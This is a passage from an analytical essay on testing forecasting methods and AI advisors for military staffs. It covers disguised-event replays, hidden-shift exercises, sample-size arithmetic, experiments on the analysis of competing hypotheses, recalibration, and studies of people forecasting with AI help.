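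This way of testing yields too few cases. If one opponent shifts every two years, collecting ten shifts takes 20 years, and the developer will have replaced the model many times by then. Testing on 40 such opponents at once would supply ten shifts in about six months, but the staff would have to assume that a warning method that works on those opponents will also work on their own.

Some researchers avoid leakage by training models only on old text. *DatedGPT* (2026) offers twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one that could be tested on the crisis of July 1914 because its training text doesn't include the outcome. The DatedGPT models have 1.3 billion parameters and the 1913 model has 7.24 billion, so all of them are small by current standards. Trying a procedure on these models can help to test the procedure, but it doesn't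 test the advisor that the staff actually uses.

Disguising a real crisis lets the staff test its own advisor on it. In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) disguised five events, including a conflict between the United States and Iran, by replacing every name and moving all the dates by the same random amount, up to 180 days. They then had three other models try to identify each event, and rejected any case that a model could still name.

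In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a model identified both countries in 45% of texts about active conflicts when only the country names were hidden, and in 10% when leaders, capitals and other revealing places were hidden too. Business news is harder to disguise. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) found that commercial models recognised the company behind masked news in 62% to 74% of cases, against a baseline of 28%. A staff can't easily tell whether a model that recognises a company also remembers what its shares did next.

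A good disguise also removes real information. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, had models predict credit downgrades from company conference calls. The models made worse predictions from disguised calls, even when the calls took place after the training cutoff and the models could not have memorised the outcomes. Nearly three-fifths of the loss came from the model reading the same passage differently. News of 10,000 layoffs, for example, means something different at a failing shop chain than at a rich technology company.

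Removing the opponent's name causes a more basic problem when testing an adversary model, because the staff wants to test the advisor's beliefs about this opponent, and the advisor may not apply them without the name. The staff can restore some of the history by adding a disguised record of the opponent's earlier behaviour. The replay then tests whether the advisor notices a break with a pattern in that record. This is useful, but it doesn't show whether the advisor would notice a break with what it learned in training.

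Forecasters cannot remember the outcome of events in a simulated world. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-run civilisations compete. Forecasters read a report on turn 60 and answer questions about turns 90 to 270, then the researchers continue the game to get the answers. The researchers can also change one fact in a saved game, such as a civilisation's form of government, and play both versions. Simulation also makes it easy to produce many rare shocks. By the last turns, about half of the treasury values fell below the 10th-percentile forecasts of the model under study.

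However, Freeciv has fixed rules and scripted opponents, which don't learn or deceive as a general staff might. Invented names can also trigger a model's opinions about real countries. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) tested models on eight made-up countries and found that the Chinese model Qwen rated "Zhaodong" highest and "Bretherland" lowest, while the French model Mistral rated "Bretherland" highest. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) keeps some parallels to real history in its fictional nuclear crises so that models can draw on what they know about strategy. When the staff is testing for a shift, though, names such as "Terluna", which suggest no particular people, are probably better.

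### An exercise with a hidden shift

Replays test the method, but an exercise can also test how well people use it. The opposing team can start with one set of rules and switch to another without telling anyone. For example, it might first protest against patrols and withdraw when challenged, then keep protesting but move supplies forward at night.

A computer should choose when the adversary's behavior switches. If the switch has a 5% chance of happening on each of 20 turns, players can't predict it from how long they have waited, and about 36% of games (0.95²⁰) never have one. Testers can use those games to measure false alarms. Every game should also include some odd but innocent events, or players will learn that anything odd means a switch.

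The organisers randomly assign staff teams to four groups, with or without an AI advisor and with or without a structured technique such as ACH. All teams get the same reports and the same amount of time, because otherwise the technique could seem to help just because people worked longer. The organisers give the advisor the opponent's record under the first set of rules. Each turn, every team writes down how likely each of the opponent's possible next moves is, how likely it is that the opponent's rules have changed, and what the commander should do. A team that reports changes on little evidence will detect real ones sooner but raise more false alarms, so the organisers should compare delays at the same false alarm rate.

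Published exercises fall well short of this. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a war game that the CIA and the investment firm In-Q-Tel held in April 2025, in which six people worked with AI assistants on a crisis between fictional countries. The players rated the game 4.25 out of 5 on average. Everyone who answered the survey agreed that the assistant "seemed accurate", and three-quarters said it had helped, which suggests that only four of the six players answered. The article reports no group without assistants and no score for accuracy, so it can't show whether the advice was good. The FOCUS programme is a larger example to follow. In it, IARPA had hundreds of people forecast outcomes in complex simulations, because nobody can re-run history.

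People who know they are being tested on hidden shifts will look for one. The staff can get a more realistic result by hiding a shift in a routine training exercise that is supposedly about something else.

The organisers should also record what happened to each warning. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) rates warnings on three scales instead of treating them as simply successes or failures: how accurate and timely the analysis was, how well the warning travelled through the organisation, and how receptive the decision-makers were. A warning can reduce the harm without preventing the event. It can also do well on one scale and badly on another. V's emails in 2023, for example, contained good analysis and reached senior officers, but changed nothing.

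These distinctions show where improvement would help most. Suppose teams detect 80% of shifts, 80% of their warnings reach the commander in time, and the commander acts on 60% of those. The staff then responds to 38% of shifts. Raising detection to 90% would bring that to 43%, but getting the commander to act on 80% of timely warnings would bring it to 51%. These ratings need judgement, so the staff should write the criteria before the exercise, when the outcome can't influence anyone.

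### How little rare events can prove

A method that catches all ten surprises in a replay could still have a true miss rate as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence, because a method with that miss rate would catch ten in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). If it misses one of the ten, the limit rises to 39%. To bring the limit down to 10%, the method has to catch 29 out of 29. Small samples also limit what a test can show about false alarms, since three quiet years without one are compatible with a true rate of one a year.

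Comparing groups of people takes even more data. Suppose the staff wants to know whether an AI advisor improves Brier scores by 0.02, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.10. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% significance test, each group needs

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 / 0.02)² ≈ 390 people.

A difference of 0.05 would need only about 63. If each team submits a single forecast, *n* counts teams.

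The four-group exercise can test both the advisor and the technique with the same 780 or so people. Testing whether the technique helps more with an advisor than without one takes about four times as many, more than 3,100, if that difference is also 0.02. The staff may care most about this result, because it plans to use the advisor and the technique together.

Testing each person both with and without the advisor would greatly reduce the number of participants needed. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.6 across participants, about 160 people are enough. But anyone who has been through one hidden shift will expect another, so half of the participants should start with the advisor and half without it.

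Asking each person more questions also helps, but less than it seems to, because answers about the same crisis tend to be right or wrong together. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster can top a benchmark by betting everything on one big outcome and getting lucky. The organisers therefore need many different scenarios as well as many people. If all 780 people face the same hidden shift, the staff will learn precisely how people handle that shift but very little about how they would handle others.

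## Whether these techniques improve calibration

Most published experiments on structured techniques and AI advice have fewer participants than those calculations require, and few measure calibration. Some count or rate the hypotheses people produce. Others measure accuracy, which depends partly on calibration and partly on how well a forecaster tells dangerous weeks from safe ones.

A forecaster can be worse calibrated than a rival and still more accurate. Suppose an opponent raids in 10% of weeks. One advisor says 10% every week, so it is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.09. Another says 50% in one week out of five and 5% in the rest. Raids come in 40% of the weeks when it says 50% and in 2.5% of the others, so all its forecasts are too high. But its Brier score is 0.07, because it gives some idea of when to worry. The score splits into parts:

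Brier score = calibration error − resolution + *q*(1 − *q*)

Here *q* is the base rate. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate, so it grows as the forecaster gets better at separating weeks when the event is likely from weeks when it is not. For the second advisor, the sum is 0.0025 − 0.0225 + 0.09.

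### Fifty British analysts

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a test of ACH on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half were randomly assigned to take a half-day course in ACH and then use it on a problem. The other half solved the same problem however they liked and took the course afterwards.

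The problem was about a captured man from an invented region with four tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, was in each tribe. They also knew which of these characteristics the man had. Bayes' rule gives the correct answer if the characteristics are independent.

| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability |
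|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

ACH made the analysts more thorough, but they were right about as often as the others.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Noted all 12 characteristics | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
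| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

ACH ranks hypotheses only by the evidence against them, but 19 of the 25 trained analysts also counted the evidence in favour. So the experiment tested ACH as people use it after half a day's training, which is probably how most staffs would use it.

A 2018 analysis covered the probabilities given by the same 50 people. The man had to belong to one of the four tribes, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. On average, they added up to 154% without ACH and 177% with it. The average error was 21 percentage points without ACH and 26 with it. If ACH made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. The plausible effects range from ACH reducing the error by 2 points to increasing it by 11, so any benefit on this task is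 probably small. The two papers count as one experiment because they describe the same people.

Both groups did badly. Someone who gave every tribe 25% would have been off by 13.5 points on average, and someone who repeated the population shares would have been off by 9.5. The typical analyst would have been more accurate if they had ignored the 12 characteristics.

### Why ACH can disagree with Bayes' rule

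ACH leaves out the odds before the evidence, which Bayes' rule starts from. That does no harm if the hypotheses start out equally likely, but here the tribes differed in size. Dividing each tribe's correct probability by its population share shows how well the characteristics fit it. The result is 1.6 for Acanda, 1.5 for Conda, 0.75 for Bango and 0.7 for Dengo. An analyst who weighed the characteristics perfectly but ignored the shares would have rated Acanda and Conda about equal, but Conda was almost six times as likely because it has six times as many people.

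Leaving out base rates makes rare explanations look more likely than they are. A technique that does this would overstate the chance of a surprise attack every week, and the commander would soon learn to discount its warnings. Some staffs might still welcome that bias after 2023.

ACH also discards supporting evidence. Suppose explanations A and B start out equally likely, and four reports each have an 80% chance of appearing if A is true and a 40% chance if B is true. An analyst would probably mark them as consistent with A and neutral for B. A fifth report has a 10% chance under A and 30% under B, so it counts against A. ACH then favours B because no report contradicts it. By Bayes' rule, the four reports multiply the odds of A by 16 and the fifth divides them by 3, so A is about five times as likely as B. A staff can avoid both errors by starting from the base rate and putting probabilities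 in the matrix, as in the river example.

### Doubtful sources

The tribe problem gave exact percentages, which real analysts seldom have. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, evidence more like that in an intelligence report. In each of six cases, the participants had to decide whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. One answer was "likely" or "highly likely" according to a background check, and two informants had NATO grades for reliability and credibility.

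The participants had said what probability each phrase and grade meant to them, so Karvetski and Mandel could work out what each person should conclude from their own numbers. But because the cases had no true answer, the experiment measured coherence, not accuracy.

ACH did not improve results on any of the measures. With or without it, participants gave the two answers probabilities that added up to between 113% and 121% on average, and the total rose with the amount of evidence. People evidently share this fault with the language models that Li and colleagues tested on Iran. The participants were also too cautious. Their own numbers implied conclusions an average of 33 points away from 50%, but they moved only 13 points from it.

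Some cases were mirror images of each other, so a consistent person would have swapped the two answers. Answers differed from a perfect swap by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without it, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. When ACH users considered a source no better than a coin toss, it still moved their scores about a third as much as a perfect source did.

Karvetski and Mandel also cite an experiment in which ACH users treated two clues that always agreed as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious made the error worse. A staff that made the same error with the five signs on one night would multiply the odds of an attack by 243 when the signs justified only 3.

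A critical review of six experiments on ACH concludes that the technique improves judgement little or not at all overall and may do harm. Mandel co-wrote the review and worked on three of the six experiments, so the evidence is less independent than it may seem. But other researchers' experiments did not show a clear benefit either.

### What defenders of the techniques say

Defenders of ACH object that no analyst ever gets a problem as tidy as the one about the four tribes. Dhami and colleagues reply that if ACH doesn't help with a tidy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a messy one. That reply is fair if ACH is meant to weigh evidence, but much weaker if it is meant to make analysts think of explanations they would otherwise have missed, because the tribe problem listed every possible answer. In 2023, the scenarios that Finkelman and his intelligence chief discussed did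 not include the right explanation, and none of these experiments shows whether ACH would have added it.

Heuer also argued that ACH helps a group see where its members disagree and keeps the argument from becoming personal. Dhami and colleagues found little evidence for this. In one small study, groups that used a shared version of ACH still held on to the explanation that the early evidence had favoured.

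The agencies could have settled some of this themselves, but Artner and colleagues found in 2016 that American intelligence did not systematically evaluate whether the techniques worked. In the study's samples, eight of 20 CIA products and four of 14 from the National Intelligence Council mentioned using one of the techniques. Products that used them generally covered a broader range of outcomes, as defenders would hope, but this may be because analysts choose the techniques for broad questions.

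A review of three of these techniques found evidence for brainstorming and devil's advocacy but not for ACH. In brainstorming experiments, people working alone usually produce more ideas in total than the same number of people working as a group, which supports having analysts write down rival accounts separately before they meet. The review's evidence for devil's advocacy includes work on how well people predict and on whether groups share what only one member knows, but neither is a measure of calibration.

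### What has improved accuracy

Correcting analysts' arithmetic afterward has worked better than telling them how to think. In the tribe experiment, dividing each analyst's four probabilities by their total cut the average error from 23 points to 13, which is about the error of someone who says 25% for everything. The correction removed a mistake without adding insight, and it even improved numbers that a computer had picked at random.

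Averaging several people's forecasts also helps. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of an attack at 20%, another puts it at 60%, and the attack comes. Their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40. Their average forecast of 40% scores 0.36, which is better by 0.04. That improvement equals the variance of the two forecasts, and the same rule holds for any number of people. In the tribe experiment, most of the gain came from the first two or three analysts. If everyone says 2%, though, the average is also 2% and averaging doesn't help. This would happen with a staff whose members all share an outdated model.

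Recalibration adjusts forecasts according to how often similar ones came true. In 2014, Mandel and Alan Barnes reported that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were too timid, and that moving them away from 50% removed much of the error. A common formula raises the odds to a power *a*:

corrected *p* = *pᵃ* / (*pᵃ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵃ*)

With *a* at 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78% and one of 90% becomes 96%.

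Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, applied this formula to 694,442 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that began in 2011. Martin averaged the forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to accurate, active forecasters, and then recalibrated the average. This method beat several machine-learning models, with an AUROC of 0.985. But the formula never changes which of two forecasts is higher, so the AUROC would have been the same without it. The result is evidence for the weighted average, but it doesn't show whether recalibration helped.

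Forecasting bots provide better evidence. *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that a similar correction improved the bots' Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. It also reports that 86% of one contest's winners averaged several forecasts, though this figure would be more informative if we also knew the share of losers who did the same.

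People can learn to give better probabilities too, but slowly. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites research in which courses combined expert teaching with feedback on each person's errors. Measuring those errors often takes 100 forecasts or more, which is about two years at one forecast per weekly patrol. Just telling people how events turned out or scoring their forecasts has not improved calibration. Training in Bayesian reasoning can work faster. In an experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, analysts gave probabilities to two alternatives and then chose one, in eight problems. Only 53% always chose the alternative they had called more likely. After brief training, 83% did. This is an improvement in coherence, which often goes with accuracy but doesn't guarantee it.

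### When a correction goes out of date

Recalibration assumes that the future will go wrong in the same way as the past. Suppose that in the old regime, raids came in 10% of the weeks when an advisor said 20%. The staff therefore sets *a* to about 1.6, which turns 20% into 10%. Then the opponent shifts, and raids come in 40% of such weeks. The expected Brier scores are:

| | Uncorrected forecast (20%) | Corrected forecast (10%) |
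|---|---|---|
| Old regime, raids in 10% of weeks | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| New regime, raids in 40% of weeks | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The correction gains 0.01 a week while the regime lasts and loses 0.05 a week after it ends. It also makes the advisor sound more certain that there will be no raid just when it should sound less certain. A correction for overconfidence, which moves forecasts towards 50%, would have reduced the loss here, though only by luck.

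The staff could estimate a new correction, but that takes time. If raids occur in eight of the first 20 such weeks after the shift, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. It is safer to drop the correction when a monitor gives an alarm and use the fallback until there are enough new cases to estimate a new one.

Weighting people by their record has the same weakness. In Martin's average, the most accurate forecaster counts up to ten times as much as the least accurate. After a shift, the analysts who best understood the old pattern would have the most influence, and someone who had been predicting a break with it would have very little. Making probabilities add up to 100% doesn't have this weakness, because it is a rule of logic that holds however the adversary behaves.

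Neither *AI forecasting in 2026* nor Martin describes a published test that tracks a correction's performance before and after a known shift. The argument rests on arithmetic, so the size of the loss in practice is unknown.

### Language models that use structured techniques

The largest comparison of language models with and without structured techniques is HypoArena, the test in *Before the Action*. The researchers tested 15 models on 988 cases built from scientific papers, company accounts, reports on computer failures and accident investigations, with the conclusions removed. Each model proposed hypotheses twice, once directly and once after choosing from 12 techniques, including ACH. Another language model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned its verdicts into ratings. The resulting ranking of the models agreed closely with that of human experts.

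On average, the techniques changed the models' ratings by almost exactly zero. Nine models improved and six got worse, with one gaining 88 points and another losing 58. A model's initial performance did not predict whether it would improve.

Averaging the published ratings by field shows a difference between kinds of case that isn't visible in the overall average. On finance, computer failures and accidents, 11 of the 15 models improved, and the average gain was about 25 points. On the scientific cases, 12 got worse, and the average loss was also about 25 points. These effects are modest, since the best and worst models were more than 360 points apart. One possible reason is that the scientific cases asked for a single hypothesis, while the others allowed as many as the evidence supported. An intelligence question is more like the accident cases. Still, Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest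 models in the test, did worse with the techniques in all six fields.

Some models worked out several explanations but left most of them out of the final answer, which the researchers call "candidate compression". This would be risky in an advisor, because an omitted explanation might be the one that fits an opponent who has changed. A staff can guard against this by asking for the advisor's reasoning as well as its answer.

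None of these models is now the newest from its developer, and none of the cases was military. HypoArena also didn't require probabilities, so it can show that a technique produces better hypotheses, but not that the technique makes forecasts more accurate or better calibrated.

### People who forecast with AI help

People usually do better with AI than without it, but often worse than the AI would have done alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average, so a typical person with AI would do better than about 70% of people without it. Where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

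In the experiments, the gain over people working alone was large when the AI was the stronger partner, but not when the person was. After a shift, an AI that was the stronger partner may become the weaker one, and the benefit could shrink or disappear. Vaccaro and colleagues did not study that situation. Their experiments also covered many tasks besides forecasting, and the measures included speed and creativity.

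*AI-augmented predictions* tested forecasting itself, with 991 people, six questions and models that are now old. Two groups could consult an AI assistant that gave forecasting advice, while a control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. The groups with forecasting advice were 24% to 28% more accurate, even though the researchers had designed one of the two assistants to be overconfident and to neglect base rates. One question had an outsized effect on the results, which is a serious problem when there are only six.

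A newer pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), had less encouraging results. In it, 77 people forecast questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. They worked in teams of three, with or without a language model, and each person entered their own forecast. Ming then grouped the AI users by how they had used it.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
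|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to confirm their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The nine people who reasoned back and forth did better than the average model and almost as well as the market. The nine who looked for confirmation did worse than the 0.25 someone would score by always saying 50%. These results alone may not justify training everyone on a staff to work like the first nine.

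But nobody assigned people to these styles, and those who reasoned with the AI were also more curious and intellectually humble than the others. The nine people may also make up only three teams. Participants may have looked up the market prices, which are public, and the paper describes no step to prevent this. In the fairest comparison, between everyone who had AI and everyone who didn't, the 42 people with AI averaged 0.136, barely better than the 0.147 without it. Most people with AI would have scored better by copying its forecast. Ming presents the study as a pilot for a larger trial and does not report calibration separately.

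*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for signs that language models' errors had spread to people who forecast on Metaculus, and found none. These forecasters are experienced and care about their calibration, so they may be harder to influence than ordinary staff officers. The study also couldn't identify which of them had used AI. A randomised trial with staff officers might turn out differently.

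### An AI that teaches caution

The best direct evidence on calibration comes from *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, in which 300 novices judged how likely white blood cells in pictures were to be cancerous. They first practised with the right answers, then saw an AI's prediction after each of their own, and finally worked without help.

The AI was right 94% of the time. Everyone saw the same underlying predictions, but in one of three forms. Some saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Others saw well-calibrated probabilities, most of them close to 0% or 100%. The rest saw only "cancerous" or "not cancerous".

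Only the overcautious version improved people's calibration, reducing their calibration error from 0.063 to 0.041. The error hardly changed in the other two groups. This is likely because the novices often gave probabilities near 0% or 100% but were right only about 70% of the time, so they couldn't justify copying the certainty of an AI that is right 94% of the time. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points in all three groups, so the better calibration did not come from recognising the cells better.

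This is a reason for a military staff to be careful with a confident advisor. If the advisor correctly forecasts for a year that a border will stay quiet, analysts may become as certain as it is without learning what it knows. The experiment suggests that showing more cautious probabilities would help, but a commander weighing the chance of an attack against the burden of a precaution needs the most accurate probability available. A staff could use the cautious probabilities in training and the calibrated ones in operations. Nobody has tested whether the benefit lasts beyond one session or carries over to forecasts about an opponent.

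### No measurement after a change in the opponent

None of these studies measures calibration after an opponent has changed its behaviour. The tribes and the blood cells followed the same rules throughout. Li and colleagues' Iran study covered a real change from talks to war, but its average score is a poor measure of calibration, and it tested models without human users.

Some early experiments on ACH came closest to testing what happens when a staff's model is outdated. Dhami and colleagues describe one from 2008, with 24 participants, in which later reports supported an explanation that the early ones had contradicted. ACH reduced bias towards the initial explanation among people with no analytic experience, but not among those who had some. It did not seem to make participants more willing to switch explanations, which a staff with an outdated model has to do. The sample was too small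 to settle the question, and the experiment measured confidence in an explanation, not whether probabilities matched outcomes.

Results from stable tasks can't fill this gap because, as the recalibration example shows, the better of two methods before a shift can be the worse one after it.

The hidden-shift exercise would measure the effect directly, but existing records could give a first answer sooner. The Good Judgment Project collected dated forecasts for four years, including 2014, when Russia seized Crimea. Researchers could compare forecasters' calibration on questions about Russia before and after the seizure. As in a replay, they would have to choose the questions by country and date without looking at the outcomes, and count each question as one case however many people answered it.
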